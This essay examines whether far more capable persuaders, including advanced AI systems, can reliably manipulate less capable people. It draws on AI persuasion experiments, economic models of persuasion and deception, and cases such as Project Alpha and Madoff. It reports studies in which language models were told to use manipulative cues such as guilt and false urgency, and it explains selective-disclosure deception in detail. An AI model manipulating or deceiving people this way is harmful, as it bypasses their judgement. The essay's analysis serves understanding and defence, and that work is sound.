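# Can Highly Capable Persuaders Reliably Manipulate Less Capable People?

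## What the claim says and how it could be measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. Economists have measured it in advertising and election campaigns, psychologists have studied it in the laboratory, and more recently several research groups have measured it in conversations between people and AI systems. People who worry about advanced AI have paid particular attention to the claim that a persuader far more capable than its target could reliably manipulate that target, and that a mind far above the human level could do this to almost anyone.

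The claim starts from ordinary experience. Intelligent people hand money to fraudsters and join cults, and whoever talked them into it was often sharper than they were, at least in some respect. If a modest advantage is sometimes enough, a large one ought to be enough nearly always. Written out in steps, the inference runs:

1. Able people sometimes manipulate other able people.
2. They succeed largely because they are more capable than their targets.
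3. Success keeps rising as the difference in capability grows.
4. So a persuader with a large enough advantage would succeed with almost any target.

Few people would dispute step 1. Step 2 is less certain, because a man who has just lost his wife may fall for a story that would not have fooled him a year earlier, even though the fraudster is no cleverer than before. Step 3 goes from "sometimes" to "nearly always", which requires separate evidence.

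Superpersuasion usually means persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. The LessWrong essay *levels of superpersuasion* accepts that a superintelligent system might have tricks that no human could comprehend, but denies that this is self-evident. It notes that a chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and suggests that a persuader limited to text may be in a similar position. The essay also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Caplan is probably right, but his example combines a very short message with about the hardest request there is. A year of daily conversation about where to put one's savings would be a different test, and the claim that highly capable persuaders can reliably manipulate less capable people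 does not specify which kind of case it covers.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a woman is selling her old car to a neighbour. She is the persuader and he is the target. She might give him the service book and suggest that he have a mechanic check the car. If he is persuaded, it is by what he learns about the car. Or she might mention, truthfully, that another buyer is coming at five, remind him that she fed his cat all summer, and keep him standing in the drive until it feels rude to say no. She has told him nothing false, but his opinion of the car has little to do with the outcome. This is manipulation, which means persuasion that bypasses or misleads the target's judgement instead of informing it. Or she might say the car has never been in an accident when she knows it has, or show him only the invoices from the good years. This is deception, which means causing a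 false belief on purpose, by lying or by selecting what the target sees.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each fits some obvious case badly. The trickery account, for example, leaves out a teenager who openly nags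 a parent for a new phone, though most people would call the nagging manipulative.

The meaning of "persuasion" varies just as much from writer to writer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, applies it to a loose set of abilities that includes deception, relationship-building and capturing attention. The two could therefore agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about how persuasive it is.

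Many experiments measure only persuasion, which makes it hard to infer manipulation from their results. They record what people think before and after a conversation, but not what caused the change. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out to study manipulation specifically, with 10,101 participants in three countries. They still called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because a changed belief could have come from manipulation or legitimate persuasion. They did count manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency, separately from results. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the AI model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to use them, against 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Both versions changed people's views more than a set of information cards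 did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In the finance and health conversations, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures.

A study can find a large persuasion effect even if the persuader manipulated no one. If an ethics board required the persuader to be honest, a small effect does not show how persuasive an unscrupulous one would be.

### What "more capable" could mean

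A capability gap is the difference in ability between persuader and target. Ability can mean at least three things here: general intelligence, knowledge of the subject, or skill at persuasion. General intelligence is the capacity to reason, learn and plan across many kinds of problem. Skill at persuasion includes sensing what will move a particular listener, when to press and what to leave out. A professor of physics may well have more general intelligence than the man who sells her a timeshare, but he knows far more about timeshares and has much more practice at selling them. In stories about clever people being fooled, the persuader often has these advantages in knowledge and skill, so the stories are weak evidence about the effect of a gap in general intelligence alone. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, goes further and argues that intelligence alone doesn't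 make people better at getting what they want from others, and can make them worse at it by making them overconfident.

Experiments can partly separate persuasive ability from general intelligence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. According to Simon, larger models were more persuasive, but additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size, and so did an instruction to pack the conversation with facts. Size is only a rough measure of general intelligence, but the result suggests that a model can become much more persuasive without becoming much more intelligent.

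A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters were coached. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This limit reduced how much relevant content the AI could deliver in a given time (its information throughput) but didn't change the underlying model. The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied somewhat with how much targets knew about the issue, from 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 at the 75th.

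The gap can also widen either because the persuader improves or because the target is weaker, and these changes may not have the same effect. Even a large gap does not guarantee influence, since any adult exceeds a four-year-old in all three abilities, yet many adults cannot get a four-year-old to put on shoes.

### What "reliably" could mean

Reliability in the demanding sense is how often a persuader gets a particular result from a particular person, having specified both in advance. Studies seldom measure this directly, but they report on parts of it, four of which matter most.

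The share of targets who move is the most intuitive of these, and economists have a standard version called the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define it as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and do not already behave as the persuader wishes:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action in question, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would have taken the action anyway. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80% of people were going to vote regardless, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. This figure needs careful interpretation because, as *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows,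 the commonly used measure does not in general estimate the causal rate of persuasion for any particular group of people. A net figure can also hide how many people the message put off. A message that wins over three people in a hundred and puts off two has the same net effect as one that wins over one and puts off none.

Experiments on conversation more often report a percentage-point shift, which is the average change in agreement on a 0-to-100 scale compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade. In the first two of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, the AI systems shifted agreement by about 14 points. Simon compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

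An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that a tenth of people moved by 100, and the difference matters for the claim about manipulating "almost anyone." In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) supports something close to the first picture, claiming that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction by about the same amount. If he is right, a 10-point shift carries only those who began within 10 points of the midpoint across it, so the share of people who change sides depends heavily on where they started. Akbulut and colleagues count flips of belief, such as a move from 49 to 51, separately from strengthening of belief, such as a move from 60 to 90. Hackenburg and colleagues report both the average shift and the share of people who changed sides. Among people who began opposed to the policy,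 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. That is an impressive lead, but about half of the opponents still did not change sides.

A persuader who can choose both the target and the request has a much easier job. According to *levels of superpersuasion*, selling a car to someone who wants one is possible, but selling one to someone who does not is "borderline impossible", and hypnosis similarly seems to need a suggestible subject who is more or less willing. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues removed only part of this advantage. Software assigned targets to persuaders at random, which is a fair test, but all the targets had signed up for paid online studies. The requests also favoured the persuaders, because the debaters had voted for the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human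 persuaders argued the same positions. When the researchers tested persuasion over money instead of opinions, a target could give away at most a £1 bonus.

The remaining measure is how long the change lasts. The same team contacted its participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such fading matters more to a persuader who wants a follower's loyalty for years than to one who needs only ten minutes of agreement to get a bank transfer.

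A hypothetical case shows how much these measures can differ. A fraudster telephones 10,000 numbers, and 20 of the people who answer send him their life savings. He is among the most powerful persuaders alive if we measure the size of the change, but he moved only 0.2% of his targets. If someone else chose a single target for him, he would almost certainly fail to get that person's savings. Most of his victims stop believing him within a week, but by then he already has their money.

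### Four ways success could depend on the gap

Step 3 of the inference is a claim about the shape of the curve that plots some measure of the persuader's success against the capability gap. If success grows steadily, each equal increase in the gap raises it by the same amount, and at some finite gap the persuader succeeds every time, as the inference requires.

Growth in the success rate might instead slow as the gap widens. Suppose a persuader succeeds with 10% of targets at a certain gap and gains five percentage points each time the gap doubles. To reach 90%, it would need sixteen doublings, or a gap 65,536 times as large. The inference would then still hold in principle, but a gap that large might never occur.

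If persuasion has a ceiling, success levels off below 100%, and a very large gap in ability produces about the same result as a moderately large one. Noughts and crosses works like this, since even the best possible player cannot beat a careful child. A ceiling on persuasion could come from a narrow communication channel, from people who stop listening, or from requests that no words would make a given person grant. It could also vary by request, from close to 100% for signing a petition to close to zero for harming one's own child.

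Success could also rise and then fall as the capability gap widens. People check both what they are told and who is telling them, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, and they may check more when they know the speaker is much cleverer than they are. A fairly strong reply is that an able persuader can imitate a less able one. Success should then fall only where the persuader cannot hide how capable it is, or where its ability leads it to misjudge people, as in the New Atlantis essay's complaint about overconfidence.

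These curves are hard to tell apart. Over a narrow range of gaps, all four can look like a gentle upward slope. General intelligence and persuasive skill also aren't measured in units that give "twice the gap" an agreed meaning, so a curve that looks steady on one scale may look slow on another. A ceiling or a fall would show up on any scale, but only if researchers tested sufficiently capable persuaders.

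## What formal models allow a stronger persuader to achieve

Economists and computer scientists have used mathematical models to work out how often a persuader of unlimited ability, who makes no mistakes, would get his way, which no laboratory experiment can test. He succeeds almost every time in some models and almost never in others, although he is equally capable in both. The difference depends mostly on what the target knows about the persuader's motives and the source of his evidence.

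### A judge who knows where the evidence comes from

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the results in full, and the judge knows which tests he chose. She is a Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

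If the prosecutor presents nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a less accurate test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

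The prosecutor can do this because he loses no convictions when the test points to innocence. A test that sometimes makes a rational judge more confident of guilt must also sometimes make her less confident. Here, the test shows that the 40 defendants it does not flag are innocent, but the judge would have acquitted them without it.

The same reasoning gives a general cap on persuasion. Let p be the target's belief in a claim before she hears from the persuader (her prior), and let t be the belief at which she would do what he wants (her threshold). Let s be the share of occasions on which he gets her to that threshold. If she updates correctly, her beliefs after hearing from him must average out to p. On a share s of occasions her belief is at least t, and on the rest it is at least zero. So:

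s × t ≤ p, and therefore s ≤ p / t

For the prosecutor this is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) gives a version in which a third of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor then gets convictions in just under two-thirds of cases, as the formula predicts.

Suppose the target thinks a claim is 1% likely to be true and will grant a request only if she is 90% sure of it. No persuader can then succeed more than 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%, of the time, and the claim would be true in most of those successes. To go from odds of 1:99 to odds of 9:1, the target needs evidence that is 891 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A persuader with a false claim can therefore produce such evidence at most once in 891 attempts on average, though he could still deceive about eleven people if he tried it on 10,000.

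The formula has no term that describes the persuader. A less capable prosecutor might choose the wrong test and win fewer than 60 convictions, and a more capable one would get closer to 60, but even the most capable could not reach 61. The success rate for each request therefore cannot exceed p / t.

For some requests the ceiling on persuasion is high. A woman might open an email attachment if she thought there was at least a 5% chance that it mattered. If she initially puts the chance at 2%, a persuader can get her to open it at most 40% of the time. If she already puts it at 5%, she will open it without any persuasion.

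Permission to lie doesn't help the prosecutor either. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing and convict nobody. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication gives the persuader a better result than his best honest test. The prosecutor reaches 60% only if he can use a test that makes errors at random. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the conviction rate falls to 30% for a prosecutor who reports honestly but may not use such a test.

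The cap rests on the strong assumption that the target understands how the information is generated and reacts to it rationally, which is how Kamenica (2019) describes targets in a review of the literature that grew out of the model. The judge, for example, knows exactly how often the test flags an innocent person. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out anything that changes what the target stands to gain or lose, such as a bribe or a threat. By the same logic, the cap does not cover a persuader who makes refusal feel shameful, since he changes what the target stands to lose by refusing and may not change her beliefs.

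### Showing only the heads

Suppose the target does not know how the persuader got his evidence. He wants her to believe that a fair coin is biased. She starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and a 90% chance that it is fair, which is odds of 1:9. He films himself tossing it n times, then shows her eight of the tosses, all heads. She thinks these are all the tosses he made.

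The biased coin would land heads eight times in a row with probability 0.7⁸, and the fair one with probability 0.5⁸. The evidence therefore seems to favour bias by (0.7 / 0.5)⁸, or about 14.8 to 1. Multiplying her starting odds by 14.8 gives about 1.64 to 1, so she now thinks the coin is 62% likely to be biased. Her arithmetic is correct and every toss she saw was genuine, but he has still deceived her by choosing which tosses she saw.

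The persuader can do this whenever he has eight heads to show, and he will get them if he keeps tossing long enough. The last column of the table gives the belief of a second target, who knows how many times the persuader tossed the coin and that he would show eight heads if he had them.

| Tosses made | Chance of having 8 heads to show | Belief in bias if she takes the 8 for the whole record | Belief in bias if she knows about the selection |
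|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5% | 62% | 44% |
| 20 | 87% | 62% | 11% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 62% | 10% |

If the first target will act once she is 60% sure, an honest persuader can get her to act at most 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, of the time. A persuader who uses 40 tosses and some editing gets her to act nearly every time. The method also works in the much harder case of the 1% prior and the 90% threshold, where an honest persuader's cap was 1.1%. He needs to show 21 heads in that case, and with 60 tosses he has about a 99% chance of getting them.

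In this model, a more capable persuader does better only if the target is mistaken about the record. He may have more time, more data to search or a better sense of what looks convincing, and each of these is like having more tosses to choose from. The second target changes her mind less as the number of tosses grows, and after 40 tosses she does not change it at all. A target does not need to know the exact number. If she suspects that the persuader would have kept tossing until he had eight heads, she has no reason to change her mind, because either coin would have produced them.

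A third kind of target, between these two, doesn't know the persuader's methods but has some experience of his record. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) puts such a judge in the courtroom example. She estimates how far she can trust the prosecutor from a sample of his record. If she finds him not credible, she acquits, which leaves her as well off as she would have been without him. The prosecutor lies least at some finite sample size, and sampling beyond that does not make him any more honest.

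### When words cost nothing

Often the persuader has no test results or film to show and can only talk. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the persuader can send without any loss and the target cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what an informed persuader can get across when his interests differ somewhat from the target's. It finds that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy, the persuader in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

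A simple version of their model shows why. A client asks a financial adviser what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only the adviser knows it. He earns commission, so he wants her to invest 10 percentage points more than that. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 10 points to the right share. She knows this and would subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on, until she could learn nothing from a precise number.

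Two vague messages can still be credible, however. Suppose he says "low" when the right share is below 30% and "high" when it is above. If she hears "low", she invests 15%, the middle of that range, and if she hears "high", she invests 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, he would like her to invest 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He does better by saying "low" when the share is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so she can believe him.

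The adviser's bias gains him nothing on average. The client invests 15% in three cases out of ten and 65% in the other seven, for an average of 50%, which is also the average of the right shares. If his bias were 25 points or more, she would ignore him completely. Making him cleverer would not give him more influence, since he already knows the right answer. His influence depends on how far his interests differ from hers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and that talk has no effect when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

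A target is in a stronger position if the persuader can hide facts but cannot misstate them. For example, a used-car dealer may have an inspection certificate that grades a car from 1 to 10, which he can hide but not forge. A dealer with a 10 will show it. Buyers therefore know that a hidden grade is 9 or less, which gives a dealer with a 9 a reason to show his. The same reasoning applies to a dealer with an 8, and so on down the scale. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches this result for a salesman who cannot misreport his data and whose buyers can tell when he has withheld some. The buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so his best reply is to disclose everything relevant.

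Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one he showed.

In both versions the buyer needs to know how much there is to disclose. Milgrom points out that she can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that a model of real concealment would make the number of facts uncertain, and leaves that model to others. The coin example has this feature, because the first target does not know how many tosses there were. A wide gap in knowledge makes omissions even harder to detect. A patient may not know which medical trials exist, let alone which ones a drug company's representative has left out. This also hurts an honest representative, who may be unable to prove that he has shown her every trial.

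### Thinking one step further than the target

The client who subtracts exactly the right amount from her adviser's figure has to work out what he would say if he knew what she would conclude from it, and follow this reasoning through to the end. Most people find this hard. Models of limited-depth reasoning, which economists call level-k models, suppose instead that people reason for a few steps and stop.

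The starting point is an adviser who tells the truth and a client who believes him. A one-step adviser expects his client to believe him, so if the right share to invest is 40%, he says 50%. A one-step client expects this and subtracts 10 points. A two-step adviser expects her to subtract 10 points, so he says 60%, and a two-step client subtracts 20. In general, if the adviser takes k steps and the client takes j, she invests (k − j) × 10 percentage points more than she should.

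The adviser wants the investor to invest exactly 10 points too much, so he wants to be exactly one step ahead of her. If he is three steps ahead, he says 70% or more, and she largely believes him and invests more than he wants. In this model, a stronger persuader gains by correctly judging how many steps ahead a particular target will think. A persuader who overestimates his target can do worse than one who thinks fewer steps ahead but judges her better.

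Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, illustrates the point with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, has to choose between an easy main road and the miserable Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lies in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao reasons that the fires must be a trick to drive him onto the main road, so he takes the Huarong Road and runs into the ambush. Kongming needed Cao Cao to take this extra step of reasoning, because a simpler man would have seen the smoke, taken the main road and escaped.

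People rarely know exactly how far an opponent will think. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, therefore models a mix of players who stop reasoning after a few steps and sophisticated players who take that mix into account. His leading example is the Allied invasion of 1944, in which a dummy army in the Thames Estuary suggested a landing at Calais while the real one was at Normandy. When sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message. When they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of listener, and even a sophisticated listener may end up defending the wrong place. The sender wins only at his second-best target, since the Allies would have preferred to attack an undefended Calais.

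There is some evidence that people do reason like this. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender wanted an action 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version of the game. When the difference was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, the only equilibrium was for the receiver to ignore the message and always choose 3. But receivers still paid attention to the messages and chose numbers that were too high. Senders exaggerated, but their messages revealed more about the true number than they would in equilibrium. The choices mostly fitted one, two or three steps of reasoning. If that is typical, a persuader needs about four steps to stay ahead of nearly everyone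 in a game this simple, and would gain nothing from being able to take more.

A persuader who addresses many people at once can do well even if most of them see through him. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a stock analyst whose audience includes some investors who believe whatever he says and others who correct perfectly for his exaggeration. Suppose that a share is worth 40 and he wants the market's average valuation to be 50. If half the investors are credulous, he says the share is worth 60. They believe him, the other half work out that it is worth 40, and the average is 50. If only a tenth are credulous, he can get the same average by saying 140.

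Kartik and colleagues prove that in this setting the analyst gets exactly the average he wants, whatever the true value is. The proof assumes no upper limit on the values he can plausibly claim. In practice even credulous investors might balk at 140, and then his influence would shrink as such investors became rarer. The result also applies only to the average. The analyst controls the market price without affecting what a sophisticated investor believes, so he might be completely reliable at moving a market but unable to deceive a particular person in it.

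### Questions that catch a brilliant liar

A target is unlikely to outguess a far more capable persuader for long. For some claims she doesn't have to, because she can ask questions that the persuader can answer correctly only if the claim is true.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he will always know. If they are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. His intelligence doesn't help him guess, because the right answer depends on a coin toss he did not see.

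This kind of exchange is called an interactive proof. The checker has limited computing power and the prover has unlimited power. He can convince her of a true claim, but he has almost no chance of convincing her of a false one. Computer scientists proved around 1990 that this works for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. One such question is whether White can force a win within a thousand moves in a version of chess on a huge board. The checker can't search all the possible games, so she turns the claim into equations and asks the prover about them at values she picks at random. If the claim is false, he has to give consistent answers at values he could not foresee, and he will almost certainly contradict himself.

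This is the most encouraging result for weak targets, because it holds no matter how wide the gap in reasoning ability. But few of the claims people argue about can be put in the required form. "This pension fund is right for you," for example, has no precise meaning that both sides have agreed on. The Bayesian models similarly require a list of the ways the world might be. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that drawing one up would be practically impossible in most cases. Researchers have nonetheless tried having weak judges question stronger debaters about less formal claims.

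A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A prover can demonstrate that a fund will double in ten years if it grows by 7.2% a year, but the client still won't know whether it will grow that fast. He can also choose which true things to prove. If he proves twenty facts that favour the fund and leaves out those that count against it, she is in the same position as the woman who saw eight heads. The checker also has to follow the procedure. She loses its protection if the man with the two balls talks her into letting him watch the coin toss.

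### Refusing to listen

A target who cannot check a claim can still ignore the persuader. In the courtroom example, a judge who ignores the prosecutor acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100, however capable the prosecutor is.

She loses nothing by this when the prosecutor uses his best honest test. That test leads her to convict 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and to acquit the other 40, all of them innocent. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as without the test, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

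If the judge ignores the prosecutor, she gets 70 verdicts right in every 100. She would get all 100 right by believing a fully honest prosecutor who knows who is guilty, but only 30 by believing a liar who calls everyone guilty. If she can't tell which kind she has, she should believe a claim of guilt only if she thinks the chance that he is honest is at least four in seven, or about 57%.

Ignoring a persuader is also harder in practice than in a model. Milgrom's sales game has an equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, but he sets it aside as unreasonable because she would hardly ignore very precise information once she had it. A target who wants this protection probably has to decide to ignore the persuader before the conversation begins. Even then, it fails if the persuader has already shaped her beliefs or can hurt her for refusing.

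How much someone loses by ignoring a persuader depends on how much the persuader knows. The judge would lose nothing by ignoring a prosecutor who knew no more about the defendants than she did. She stands to lose 30 correct verdicts only because the prosecutor knows who is guilty, and she would lose more by ignoring a persuader who knew more than she did about every subject.

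## Cases of able people deceived, and the AI-box games

In the coin example, the woman reasoned correctly but was misled because she did not know how the persuader had got his eight heads. Several well-documented deceptions of able people worked in much the same way. They also bear on the second step of the inference, that manipulators succeed largely because they are more capable than their targets. If that were true of general intelligence, the deceivers in these cases should usually have been cleverer than the people they fooled.

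### Two magicians in a university laboratory

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, looked for people who could bend metal with their minds. His two star subjects, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, were teenage magicians working with James Randi, a stage performer who also had a career exposing psychics. Their hoax became known as Project Alpha.

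Shaw and Edwards used simple methods. *Project Alpha*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, quotes Randi's account of the metal bending. Spoons and keys lay on the laboratory table, each with a paper tag on a loop of string, and the staff measured each object before and after a session. Shaw and Edwards swapped the tags, so a spoon no longer matched its earlier measurements even though nobody had bent it.

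In another test, Edwards took a stapled envelope into a quiet room to "concentrate" on the picture inside. He pulled out the staples, looked, and put them back. According to the Washington Post article attached to the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), he once dropped a staple in the dark and could not find it. He asked to feel the envelope again, announced what was in it, and ripped it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple, and the staff scored the test as a psychic hit.

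The pair also studied the laboratory's videotapes to learn what the cameras could see. When one camera operator was too watchful, Edwards picked him as an assistant for an experiment, and a less careful colleague took over the camera.

Phillips had degrees from Cambridge and Stanford, and nothing suggests that either teenager was more intelligent than he was. They knew far more about conjuring, but Phillips could have made up for much of this by following the precautions Randi had already sent him. These included testing one object at a time, marking it permanently and never letting a subject change the procedure. Randi had also offered to watch the experiments at his own expense, but Phillips answered that he could manage without him.

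Phillips also came close to working it out. Krippner (2016), in a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, describes how the teenagers got into the laboratory through a window one night and staged some effects for the staff to find in the morning. Phillips told a colleague that a couple of young rascals had fooled him, but he did not tell his staff because he could see no reason why the two would play tricks. He set aside the right explanation because he did not know what his subjects wanted, whereas the judge in the courtroom model always knew that the prosecutor wanted convictions.

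Some visitors were harder to fool. Krippner, who was then president of the Parapsychological Association, and his colleague William Braud visited in February 1982 and concluded that they were looking at a hoax. Braud had watched one of the pair through a one-way window, handling what appeared to be an invisible thread. The visitors even suspected that Randi had sent them. Randi says he had told Shaw and Edwards to confess at once if anyone asked directly whether they were faking, but Krippner and Braud never asked. (A university spokesman later claimed that someone had asked and that the pair had not owned up. Shaw and Edwards remember hearing only that there were rumours.)

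The laboratory took Randi's advice in the summer of 1981, saw no psychic effects after that, and stopped working with the pair in 1982. Phillips (2015) complains in *The Project Alpha Papers* that popular accounts leave this out, and he has a point. He told the Post that he had at one stage been "80 percent sure" the powers were real, but the laboratory never published a firm claim. The change in 1981 is the most informative part of the story for the question of capability. Shaw and Edwards were as clever and skilled after that summer as before it, but their regular successes stopped because the staff changed the procedure.

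Able investigators had made a similar mistake a century earlier. In 1882 William Barrett, a professor of physics in Dublin, tested a clergyman's four daughters and a servant girl who claimed to read minds. He calculated that the odds against their succeeding by guesswork in one experiment were more than a million to one, but this had no bearing on whether they were cheating. The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that the investigators took six years to discover the cheating.

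### Conan Doyle and the cardboard fairies

In 1917 Elsie Wright, who was sixteen, and her cousin Frances Griffiths, who was nine or ten, took two photographs in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley. They appeared to show the girls with fairies and a gnome. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes and a committed spiritualist, published the pictures in *The Strand Magazine* in 1920 as evidence that fairies exist. The fairies were cardboard cut-outs based on illustrations in a children's book, and the girls had stood them up with hatpins.

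Conan Doyle did consult photographic experts. According to The Public Domain Review's *Sir Arthur and the Fairies*, they found no sign of doctoring but warned that someone who knew enough about photography could have faked the pictures. He thought this cleared the girls, since such tricks would be "entirely beyond" two children of the artisan class. But he had not allowed for Elsie's three years at art college or her work making composite pictures in a photographic laboratory, both recorded in Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies*. Checking for doctoring was also of limited use, because the girls had taken unaltered photographs of cardboard figures.

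Conan Doyle's awareness of a capability gap helped to deceive him. He believed he was far more capable than the girls and concluded that they could not have fooled him. An obviously brilliant persuader would not have this advantage, but one who could appear less capable than the target might.

He next sent an investigator to Yorkshire as a precaution, but he chose Edward Gardner, who already believed in fairies. Some people who studied the pictures added to the deception without any help from the girls, saying they could see that the fairies were moving. On Magazine's *The Cottingley Fairies* quotes a 1982 interview in which Elsie explained that the cut-outs had been standing in a breeze.

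The two children did not set out to fool a famous man, though the case is often told as their triumph over one. They took the first pictures three years before he published them, and many others who saw the pictures suspected a fake. The pictures circulated until they reached him, and he badly wanted them to be real, so the case does not show reliability in the demanding sense, which requires a target chosen in advance.

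### Madoff and the man who checked his figures

Bernard Madoff deceived banks, charities and professional fund managers with a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays existing investors with money from new ones. He had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, and the returns he reported were attractive and very steady but not spectacular. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, almost none of which existed.

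Stephen Greenspan, a psychologist who had just published *Annals of Gullibility*, was among those who lost money. He had put a good part of his retirement savings into a fund that invested with Madoff. A few weeks later, he admitted in the *Wall Street Journal* that he knew very little about finance, had been too lazy to learn, and had relied on people who seemed to know more. Most people choose a surgeon this way, and it usually works. It fails when the people who seem to know more are relying on one another. Ten well-informed friends might recommend the same investment even though none of them has seen evidence of a single trade.

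Greenspan's expertise in gullibility did not protect him, because he needed to know about options. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, had that knowledge. His employers wanted a product to compete with Madoff's, and around 2000 they asked him to work out how Madoff did it. He later told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and needed about four hours of modelling to satisfy himself. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and to limit his losses with options. He had reported only three losing months out of 87, while the American stock market had 28 over the same period. Markopolos also worked out that too few of the relevant options existed for Madoff to be doing what he said.

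Markopolos compared Madoff's claims with public figures that Madoff could not alter, so he did not have to be a better judge of character than Madoff's clients or outwit Madoff in conversation. His position was close to that of the colour-blind woman with the two balls, whose questions protected her however clever the man was.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made an even simpler check. Its inspector general found afterwards that staff had received six substantive complaints about Madoff but had never verified his trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the central depository that holds American shares. He later said he expected them to call the depository the following Monday and find that the shares were not there. Madoff certainly knew more about trading than some of the examiners he dealt with, and his reputation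 intimidated them. But at this point he had run out of ways to deceive them, and he avoided exposure only because they never called the depository.

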